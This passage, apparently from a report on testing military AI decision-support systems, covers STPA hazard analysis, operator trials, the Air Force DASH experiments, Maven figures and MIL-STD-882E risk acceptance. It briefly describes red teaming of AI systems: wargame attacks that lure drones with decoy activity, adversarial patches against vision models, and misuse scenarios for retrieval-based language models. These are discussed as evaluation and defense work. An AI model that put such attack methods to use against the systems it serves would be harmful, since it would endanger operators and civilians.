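The older way to find hazards is to ask how each part could fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), as *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes it, analysts list the ways each component could fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from the system failure and break it down into the combinations of events that could produce it.

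An FMEA of the target-ranking system would catch a radar with a faulty clock, a dead server or a broken screen. It would probably miss the headquarters that shuts down its own link, because the link has not failed and the screen is working as designed.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in which no component failed. A Navy pilot following a test plan aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the aircraft's software switched to a missile in a better position, as its designers had intended, but that missile was live.

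They also claim that, in every comparison so far, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This is a strong claim from people who developed and teach the method, and other researchers are more measured. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two comparisons for autonomous ships that ranked STPA first for covering the most important hazards. It also cites one team that recommended using STPA together with FMEA on maritime systems, and another that tried four methods on automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

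Using both methods seems right for a command post. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. If the main server and its backup share a tent, someone checking the hardware is more likely to notice this than someone studying the flow of orders.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, a group looks for ways to attack a system as an adversary would. Unlike an analysis on paper, a red team that fools the detector has shown that an enemy could do so too. But red teams look for deliberate attacks, so they can miss hazards that arise without enemy action, such as a commander reading a frozen list.

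Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, cite earlier work from their own organization, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It found that teams red-teaming generative AI concentrated on the model instead of the whole system and did not connect their successes to real-world harm. For example, a prompt that makes a chatbot produce something offensive may have no bearing on whether a shell hits a house.

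Security-oriented STPA, or STPA-Sec, tries to combine the two approaches. It keeps the same four steps, but analysts also consider how an adversary could cause each unsafe control action. For UCA-2, an enemy might stage suspicious movement two kilometers away to draw the drone away from the farm before the launcher leaves. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025) applies the method to a representative decision-support system. Its examples of unsafe control actions include AI outputs that bypass validation and feedback that arrives late when time is short.

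Walsh and colleagues tested the combination in a wargame about a drone swarm that guards a base under a single human operator. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defenses. A red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified form of the method to plan 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

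In the wargame, dressing intruders as friendly troops failed because blue had planned to identify its own side with visual tags. Another attack succeeded by creating ambiguous signs of activity that drew a drone off its route, and blue had no defense against it. The wargame could not show whether patches printed with patterns meant to confuse the vision model would work, so Walsh and colleagues concluded that this needed a practical test.

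The blue team also missed an entire hazard, that a drone could become uncontrollable. One exercise is not enough to estimate a general miss rate for STPA-Sec, but it is good evidence that a competent team using a systematic method can overlook about half of what a motivated opponent will think of. That is a good reason to give the finished analysis to someone who wants to defeat it.

### Language models that retrieve documents

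Some planning assistants search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. DoD's manual on testing AI excludes generative models, so testers need another way to find the hazards in these assistants.

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (2025) presents a method that Charnetzki and Pomales developed at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, for the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing. They found that listing hazards from scratch was very difficult and slow, even for experts, and that long lists overwhelmed program managers and users. So they used STPA and published research to build a reusable model of how harm arises, in which a user enters a query, the system generates an output, and a user acts on it. They drew six scenarios from this chain.

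A fictional case shows how a program would use the scenarios. It is about intelligence analysis but is recast in business terms, with an analyst who looks for trends in competitors' activities. AI specialists rate how likely each scenario is on technical grounds, and users rate how badly it would hurt the mission. The ratings in the table are from this fictional case.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Matching tests |
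|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | Red teaming of the safeguards and of the system's resistance to misuse; benchmarks |
| A user engages in unauthorized use | Low | Moderate | Red teaming of the safeguards and of resistance to such use |
| The system generates unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Low | Low | Red teaming aimed at that content; benchmarks |
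| Unacceptable output goes undetected | High | High | User tests of error detection; scores for answers and retrieval; benchmarks |
| The user cannot correct unacceptable output | Low | High | User tests of corrections, fallbacks and fail-safes |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests combined with measures of trust |

"Unacceptable output goes undetected" was the only hazard rated high on both scales. It also has the widest choice of tests, which is useful because testers often lack access to the model. They can observe whether users catch wrong answers with only the finished product, and if they have access to the retrieval step, they can also measure whether it finds the right passages.

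Testers can measure retrieval with context precision and context recall, which work like precision and recall for the launcher detector but count relevant passages instead of launchers. They can then score faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved passages support the answer. But an answer can be faithful to a report from 09:18 and wrong by 10:00, so good scores on all these measures do not show that a user would notice an outdated answer.

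User tests are the only tests proposed for two of the six scenarios, those about correcting output and about reliance. A program that cannot get operators for its trials will have no data on either. The model also fits agentic AI less well. Its chain has a human at both ends, but an agent pursues a goal by choosing its own sources and tools, and may take dozens of steps after the query before a human looks again.

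### Who must be in the room

Foreseeing the frozen-list scenario takes two pieces of knowledge that one person rarely has. A developer knows that the screen keeps the last list and that the server calculates the ages, while an operator knows that headquarters shut down their links to avoid being found. Each fact is harmless alone, and neither person has a reason to mention it until someone asks what could make the commander approve a strike on an empty farm.

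Operators also know where actual work differs from the manual, which developers cannot learn from the code. They can tell the team, for example, that clerks copy the list onto a whiteboard, that people stop reading warnings after the third in an hour, or that "approved" on the radio sometimes means "approved once the drone confirms".

Sometimes operators cannot say why they do something, and the team has to work it out from their behavior. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in Austria whose pedals kept breaking, although pilots did not break the same pedals in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so pilots kept pressing the brakes. Fixing the software was a better solution than blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals.

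Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how the Army Aviation and Missile Command's safety office is adapting its assessments. The office helps certify that equipment is safe for its intended use before soldiers receive it. The Army has traditionally handled risks from the equipment separately from risks in operations. Mutuel wants analysts to assess them together, and uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to supplement the existing safety process.

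Her sample list of stakeholders for an aviation mission includes the joint commander, planners, aircrew, drone operators, maintainers, ground scouts, pilot instructors and noncombatants. It excludes enemies because it covers only people whose losses the designers want to prevent. Noncombatants will not attend the meeting, so someone, perhaps a legal adviser or a specialist in civilian harm, has to speak for them.

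Mutuel's lessons are mostly about people: the team needs a trained facilitator and representatives from operations, engineering, maintenance and training, and the people invited should change with each step. When the office tried the approach on a planned family of Army aircraft and drones, it found missing interfaces and produced test cases that involved several disciplines. Mutuel nevertheless calls such methods "not a complete solution" for AI whose uses remain flexible and uncertain.

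### Objections to STPA

The most practical complaint about STPA is the amount of work it takes. In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analyzed a fairly modest Aerospace Corporation tool that reads managers' weekly reports and flags risks that several customers share. They drew 13 control structures, found 155 loss scenarios and proposed more than 100 mitigations. Analyzing a command network with hundreds of users could produce thousands of scenarios and mitigations.

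Defenders reply that a team can start with a coarse diagram and add detail only where it finds trouble. Researchers have also proposed ways to sort the results (*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, 2025) and to have language models help with the analysis (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025). The best evidence that the work can be quick comes from the Air Force. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that Air Force testers applied STPA before machine-learning agents flew a large drone for the first time in July 2023. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) puts the time at one to two weeks. That is a short time for a flight test, but the testers were analyzing a single aircraft rather than a network of headquarters.

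The results also depend heavily on the analysts. Thomas and Young audited a multi-year government effort to apply STPA to a high-consequence information system. They scored it on 70 items from an industry standard, SAE J3307, and 57 got zero, meaning the team had not addressed them at all. The engineers were talented, but they had no experienced facilitator, no formal training in the method and no plan for applying it. The standard came out only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start.

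Thomas and Young conclude that the team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the analysis it requires. Their evidence for this case is convincing, but the same reply could excuse any disappointing result. Both men also have a stake in the method, since Thomas helped develop STPA and Young, a consultant, created its security version. A standard also lets an auditor check that a team performed each step, which is easier than checking that the team found the hazards.

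More independent evidence suggests that training will not remove the problem. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme and Stanton report that three methods showed only weak to moderate stability and accuracy in predicting risks, with no statistically significant difference between them. They still see merit in systems-based methods, which include STPA, provided that researchers make them more reliable. A program office would be sensible to have a second team analyze the most dangerous part of the system without seeing the first team's answers.

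The last objection is that STPA gives no probabilities, although the officials who accept risk usually score a hazard by its severity and probability. Leveson and Thomas left them out on purpose. Metal parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, but software and people do not fail at random in that way, and early in development any probability is often a guess. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on DoD's risk matrix, adds that hazards nobody can quantify tend to be overlooked until an accident occurs.

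These are good reasons to distrust an early number, but they do not help an official who can afford only one of 40 repairs decide which to choose. Trials can provide some of the missing figures, such as how often a staff approves a strike from a frozen screen, but not how often headquarters will have to shut down their links in a future war.

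## Trials with operators and what their results show

A hazard analysis can show that a frozen screen might lead a staff to fire on an abandoned farm, but not how often this would happen. To find out, testers have to watch officers use the software and record what they decide.

### Three kinds of team

Suppose testers write 100 scenarios around the target list, each ending in a decision to strike or hold fire. In 60, a launcher is at the listed position and the rules allow a strike. In the other 40, the object is a decoy or a tractor, or the launcher has left. Human-only staffs work through the scenarios with the maps, radios and reports they use today. Combined teams also get the software and may overrule it. For the AI-only condition, testers treat each recommendation as the final decision, even if nobody plans to use the software that way.

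A trial needs to test the staff alone, the software alone, and the two together. A combined team that gets 90 percent of its decisions right may still be worse than the staff it replaces. If it does no better than the software alone, the officers are adding delay without improving the decisions.

The trial has to use the same scenarios to test work with and without the software, but a staff that has already played a scenario remembers the answer. Testers can therefore divide the staffs into two groups. The first group plays scenarios 1 to 50 unaided and 51 to 100 with the software, and the second does the reverse. Half the staffs in each group start with the software, so that practice does not favor either condition.

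The software may make too few mistakes during an exercise to show how people handle them, so testers also seed errors by changing some recommendations without telling the staff which ones. But officers who have seen five bad recommendations in one morning will check everything, which they would probably not do with software that is wrong once a week. With only two errors in 100 scenarios, though, testers learn very little about how well people catch them. A reasonable compromise is to keep errors fairly rare and pool the results of many staffs.

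Testers cut or delay the data link in some runs. In some, they also set a time when the launcher will leave, so that a slow decision has consequences. They need to test each pressure alone as well as both together, or they won't know which one caused a bad result. Officers who grade plans should not know whether a human or a machine wrote them.

### Scoring the decisions

Precision is the share of approved strikes that were valid, and recall is the share of valid targets that the team approved. Detection of wrong advice is the share of the software's wrong recommendations that the staff overruled. Rejection of good advice is the share of its correct recommendations that they overruled. Decision time runs from the moment a sighting appears until the staff decides. Operators can rate their workload from 0 to 100 after each run.

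Here are some made-up results for the 100 scenarios:

| Measure | Humans only | AI only | Combined team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes approved | 50 | 66 | 57 |
| Valid strikes among them | 45 | 54 | 52 |
| Precision | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall (60 valid targets) | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong advice detected | n/a | n/a | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Good advice rejected | n/a | n/a | 4 of 82 (5%) |
| Typical decision time | 6 minutes | 5 seconds | 2 minutes |
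| Workload | 70 | n/a | 55 |

The software was wrong 18 times, recommending 12 invalid strikes and advising against firing on 6 real launchers. The combined team rejected 7 of the 12 invalid strikes and hit 2 of the 6 launchers despite the software's advice, but it also rejected 4 valid strikes.

The combined team hit seven more launchers than the unaided staff and took a third of the time. Each made five wrong strikes. The software alone would have hit two more launchers than the combined team, but it would also have made seven more wrong strikes.

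The totals can hide automation bias. To find it, testers look at the 12 scenarios in which the software recommended an invalid strike. Suppose the unaided staff approved 2 of those strikes and the combined team approved 5. The three extra approvals suggest that the software led people into mistakes they would not have made alone. Its advice also prevented three mistakes in other scenarios, so precision did not fall.

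Averages across conditions can mislead in the same way. The team caught half of the wrong advice, but it might have caught all 8 errors that occurred while the data link worked and only 1 of the 10 that occurred while it was down. An official who saw only the 50 percent figure would not know that the team missed almost all the errors under jamming.

Operators can also trust software too little. In a test several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A trial that counted only the errors assistants made while in use would have missed this problem.

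### What the DoD manual requires

The DoD manual requires a check of how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it goes beyond the conditions it was built for. Testers could pause a run just before the software responds and ask the operators what it will recommend. If they are right 18 times out of 20 in clear weather and 6 times out of 20 in snow, they understand the software only in clear weather.

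To test the manual's requirement on reacting to unexpected behavior, testers could freeze the target list and record how long the staff takes to notice and how long it then takes to start working safely from telephone reports. If the staff notices after two minutes but needs another 40 to find its paper maps, it has a training problem that a better on-screen warning will not solve.

Other required measures include usability, the quality of user instructions and support, how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. The manual also lists confidence between user and system. Relying on this measure alone is risky, because confidence in a bad tool makes things worse. Testers should check whether operators' confidence rises and falls with the tool's accuracy.

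The manual defines "workload" in this list, unusually, as how much work the system can handle. A test team could therefore meet the requirement by reporting that the server processes 10,000 sightings an hour, without checking whether the officers were exhausted. Elsewhere, however, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which would cover exhaustion.

The manual sets no minimum number of trials and leaves testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its suggestions concern the variety of the data. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data, and check whether the test includes the combinations of conditions that occur in operations. A detector may work in snow or with a damaged camera, but fail when the two occur together. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, but six well-chosen runs can cover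 every combination of any two conditions. This is an efficient way to find faults, though six runs are far too few to estimate how often those faults will occur.

### How many trials are enough

A staff that completes 100 trials without firing on an abandoned position could still have a failure rate above zero. A staff that fails in one of every 200 trials, on average, would probably complete 100 without a failure.

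If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because a clean record would be surprising if the true rate were any higher. Solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent after 30 trials without a failure and about 3 percent after 100. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure in 100 trials raises it to about 4.7 percent.

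To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need about 2,995 trials without a failure. At 20 minutes each, that takes roughly 1,000 hours, or 25 forty-hour weeks for a single staff. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 percent chance of completing all the trials without a failure.

Whether an error rate of 0.1 percent is strict depends on how often people use the system. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after large language models were added. At that volume, an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean five errors a day. A rate of 3 percent, which 100 trials without an error could not rule out, would mean 150.

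The formula also assumes that every trial gives new information. If 100 trials consist of 10 scenarios played 10 times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, then the testers effectively have 10 trials, and the upper bound rises from 3 percent to 26 percent. If the outcome depends only partly on the scenario, the bound is between those two figures. Repetition reveals even less about software that always gives the same answer to the same input. The same problem arises when a single staff plays every trial, because another staff might have different habits.

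More trials can't fix an unrepresentative set of scenarios. Suppose testers run 90 trials with a working data link and 10 under jamming. They see no failures in the first group and 3 in the second, so the overall failure rate is 3 percent. If the enemy jams the link half the time, the same results imply a failure rate of 15 percent, though the 30 percent failure rate under jamming is based on only 10 trials.

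Engineers can test a detector on many thousands of stored images, so large samples are practical when they test the software alone. The manual also lets testers simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, provided they check that the simulation is realistic. But a simulated officer is a poor substitute for a real one for testing whether people will notice an error. Trials with staffs therefore have smaller samples, which can show that a failure is common but will rarely show that it is very unlikely.

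### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, companies build planning tools in about two weeks. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, then try the tools in a simulated fight. Three experiments in 2025 tested different parts of the battle managers' job, so the results don't form a trend.

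The first DASH sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, with four industry teams, one Air Force coding team, and American and Canadian battle managers. The tools had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable against something on the battlefield. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that battle managers first played a scenario without the tools, then similar ones with them. The combined teams' average decision time fell to about a seventh, the tools produced three times as many valid options, and their errors were "on par" with human ones.

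This design includes a baseline of unaided runs, which many software demonstrations lack. But the aided runs always came second, so the battle managers had already practiced. They had also spent the sprint helping developers refine the tools. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could easily hide a moderate rise in errors caused by using the tools.

The second experiment, in July 2025, covered choosing the best available weapon for a target. Developers watched crews work unaided, built their tools, and then compared human-only with human-machine performance. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, again with similar accuracy. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems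 in an hour.

That is about 300 options per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 would be wrong, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review all 300. At the same error rate, a tool that generates 30 times as many options also generates 30 times as many bad ones. The value of so many options depends on how well the software or the staff can sort them.

Henley reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of a tool's recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The developers found the change after seeing where the tool went wrong, so the higher figure may not hold for new problems.

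Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, was more cautious than the press release. He said the tools had produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. Claude told The War Zone that a tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A tired officer could easily approve that plan, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target would all look right until someone checked the weather. Errors like this are good ones to plant deliberately in a trial.

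Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances". He expected a human to remain in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that the options were viable.

### The 97 percent result

In September 2025, the third experiment tested tools that produce whole courses of action for tasks such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those humans produced. The tools took less than a minute, while humans took about 19 minutes.

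Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems that covered several military domains. Most participants were used to air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked under time pressure with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use. The people and the AI tools worked from the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it and the best tools did not.

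The scenario was new to the tools too, so the comparison was not entirely unfair to the humans. But it measured how people cope with a mass of new material in an hour more than how an experienced staff plans a familiar operation. It would have been useful to also test a human staff with a good searchable copy of the briefing. If that staff's score had risen from 48 to 80 percent, much of the tools' advantage would have come from remembering the documents.

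The company behind the best tool had also put a lot of work into standardizing the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to do that work again whenever the guidance changed, so any comparison of planning speed should include the time it takes.

The 97 percent figure is the best score among several tools. The Air Force did not identify the companies, and the public accounts give no scores for the other tools. Picking the highest score afterward favors lucky tools as well as good ones. The accounts also omit the number of options used to calculate the percentage. If it was 29 out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 percent, even if the options were independent. Options for the same problem often share assumptions, which makes the uncertainty larger.

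The weather problem from the second experiment also remained unresolved. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so human controllers announced effects such as a closed airfield. A tool could therefore score 97 percent without showing that it had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, but that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that forces can execute. If each step were done correctly 97 percent of the time and errors were unrelated, about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors.

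First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, told Henley that she began as a skeptic and came to trust the tools more. She said some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. That could be healthy trust, because she knew the plans were incomplete. Testers could check this by planting errors in the unfinished 20 percent and then in the 80 percent that looks finished. Automation bias would probably show up in the 80 percent, because people stop checking that part.

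### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined several tools for the first time in this series. Each simulation used three tools from different industry teams: one identified objects, one matched them with available capabilities, and one generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. The article gives no error rates.

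Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could do five or six in that time. The team had also had that week to practice, which weakens the comparison.

Connecting tools from different companies lets the government replace a weak one, but it also adds to the testing. If three companies each offered a tool for each of the three functions, there would be 27 possible chains, and a tool that works well with one partner may misread the output of another.

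Another DASH experiment followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs, runs with the companies' tools, and changes to the rules of engagement during play. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured each run in real time, so vendors and operators could immediately see the effect of the tools. The laboratory's researchers also collected data on human factors. But the official account contains no figures for accuracy, detection of wrong advice, or workload.

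Ohlund said future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are more realistic but, like target rankings, harder to score, because experienced officers can disagree about the right answer.

### What Maven's figures mean

The best-known accuracy figures for the Maven Smart System come from press reports in 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. The system has since gained new data feeds and language models, so these figures do not measure its current performance.

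Even for 2024, the figures leave out much of what a tester would want. They show correct identifications but not false alarms, and a detector can find more launchers simply by labeling more trucks as launchers. They also compare the machine with the analyst without showing how the two performed together. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Together they would approach that rate only if the analyst could tell which answer was right when they disagreed.

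A single average also hides differences between places and targets. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, the system has spotted rocket launchers in Yemen and drug boats in the Caribbean. A score from one of those settings would not reliably predict performance in the other.

The XVIII Airborne Corps has probably had more practice with the Maven Smart System than any other headquarters. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the corps developed it through a series of targeting experiments called Scarlet Dragon, which began in late 2020 and ran for at least 10 rounds. Repeated exercises with real staffs are an excellent way to find out what users need, but they are a weaker test of how the system will serve other headquarters, because by the tenth round the corps had shaped the software around its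 own habits.

Speed is another difficulty. Manson told GZERO Media that more than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven, and that the process behind commanders' decisions moves so fast that it is getting harder to cross-check. At 5,000 targets a day, one person checking around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. Headquarters have many people, and not every target needs the same care, but a trial that gives officers five minutes per target won't show how well they check targets at a rate of 5,000 a day.

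### When the sponsor runs the exercise

The team that runs DASH also develops the Air Force's future battle-management software. It chooses the problems, invites the companies and announces the results. It therefore has a reason to present the results favorably, and the phrase "best in class" may reflect its interest in continuing the program.

Sponsors can still prove that something is possible, because one working demonstration is enough. DASH showed that software can produce a detailed option in seconds and that tools from rival companies can exchange data. Faults that a sponsor reports are also good evidence, because the sponsor has little reason to invent them. Claude's account of unviable options is therefore more informative than a press release's claim of equal accuracy.

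It is much harder for a sponsor to establish how often the tools fail. The measured failure rate depends on which scenarios are chosen, how experienced the human team is, how "viable" is defined and how runs that went wrong are treated, and a sponsor can bias any of these without intending to. Developers and operators worked side by side during the sprints. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but it means that the operators who tried it had often helped to shape it.

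The Air Force could make the results much more persuasive by publishing every tool's scores, the number of options graded, the grading rules, and the results for aided and unaided teams on the same problems. An independent test team could then repeat the trial with new scenarios and operators who had not worked with the developers. The sponsor could still run its own experiments, which are cheap and fast and reveal problems early.

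### A common test harness

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a test harness, which is common software for running and scoring tests on any AI model. Defense News correspondent Peck reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had joined the effort and that proposals were due by March 24.

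The announcement called for tests of whether human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The harness had to let experts compare workload, usability and mission performance across all three conditions. It also had to simulate stress and degraded networks repeatably, run automated attacks on the models, and favor no vendor or type of model. The results had to include a clear statement of what counts as a good score and be easy for decision-makers to understand.

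These requirements would fix several weaknesses in the DASH results. With a common harness, testers could run every tool on the same problems, publish the full range of scores, and repeat the trial when a company released a new version. They could also cut the data link at the same moment for each staff, instead of relying on an exercise controller to time it with a stopwatch.

A harness can replay a scenario for a model thousands of times overnight, but each new measurement of a human team requires officers who have not seen the scenario. Companies could also tune their tools to any scenarios the harness reuses, so the government would have to keep writing new ones and withhold them, as it does with the independent test data for a detector.

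## How hazards are scored and who signs for them

In a trial, staffs may approve a strike on an abandoned position in 2 runs out of 100. Someone then has to decide whether the force can accept that risk. In the United States, program offices use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense system-safety standard, to give each hazard one of four risk levels. The level determines how senior an official must sign for the risk.

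In June 2026 GlobalSpec still listed Change 1, the September 2023 amendment to the 2012 standard, as the current version. The department had looked for a replacement because US law requires agencies to use non-government standards where practical. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that a working group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group's technical experts had also found 62 gaps in the existing standard, and that the Air Force would draft a new edition if the department decided to keep it.

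### The hazard log

Under the standard, a program records every hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can open. Each entry lists the possible mishap, the mitigations, the evidence that they work and every acceptance of the risk. It also has three kinds of score. The initial risk is the first assessment and stays fixed as a baseline. The target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. The event risk applies to one configuration of the system at one event, such as a trial or fielding.

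An entry for the outdated target list might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The list can show an old position as though it were current |
| Mishap | A shell hits a house after the launcher has left and a family has returned |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic, probable: high |
| Mitigations | Automatic deletion after 15 minutes; age shown in red; rule requiring a fresh sighting |
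| Event risk, live-fire trial on a cleared range | Catastrophic, improbable: medium |
| Event risk, fielding | Catastrophic, remote: serious |
| Target risk | Catastrophic, improbable: medium |

The software is the same in both events, but here the fielding needs a more senior signature than the trial.

### Severity and probability

The standard has four categories of severity. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is negligible. Each category also has a threshold for environmental damage.

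A hazard that could kill even one person goes in the top severity category, so a shell that could kill one person gets the same severity score as a strike that could kill forty. Because almost any targeting error could kill someone, severity does little to distinguish the hazards of a target list, and differences in their risk scores come mostly from probability.

Programs can describe probability in words, such as "unlikely, but possible", but under the standard, numbers are preferable where representative data exist. An optional appendix gives example bounds, which appear in brackets below.

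| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

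A hazard that could kill is rated medium or higher until designers remove it. No amount of training or warning is enough to move it to the separate rating "eliminated".

After the first score, the team looks for mitigations in the standard's order of preference, from designs that remove the hazard down to procedures and training. It estimates how much each would reduce the risk, chooses which to use, and must then verify through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that they work. For a target list, nearly all mitigations reduce the probability of harm rather than its severity. Even a smaller warhead, which might spare the house next door, could still kill someone in the farmhouse.

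### The signatures

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, names the officials who accept each level:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the head of acquisition for a military department or agency (or the defense acquisition executive) | Yes |
| Serious | Official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
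| Medium | Program manager | No |
| Low | Program manager | No |

Whoever signs for a hazard must do so before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. Program reviews and fielding decisions must also cover the status of every serious and high risk.

The user representative must be a peer of the official who signs for the risk, so a captain cannot concur when an assistant secretary signs. Before a trial, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. Before fielding, the representative comes from the command that formally represents the system's users. No one in this process concurs on behalf of civilians who could be harmed.

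A military department can also approve its own version of the matrix. The Air Force (2026) did this for Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center. The center's commander accepts high risks, and the safety offices above the center are notified within five working days. Arnold calls DoD's serious risks "medium", and a group or division commander accepts them. It calls DoD's medium and low risks "low", and a squadron commander accepts them. For software, however, it treats serious risks as high. These rules cover Arnold's own systems, not the fielding of a command network, but they show that the meaning of "medium" in a hazard log depends on which matrix the team used.

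### Portfolio acquisition executives

In November 2025, Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace program executive officers. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives the new executives authority to move money and adjust a system's features quickly. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, described the aim as a shift from a culture of compliance to "one of calculated risk-taking", according to Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025).

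The Air Force redesignated all its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives on July 4, 2026. According to Air Force ACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the two titles mean the same thing in the service's process guide until policy is updated. The redesignated officers also received authority over program milestones, except for the largest programs and some special cases.

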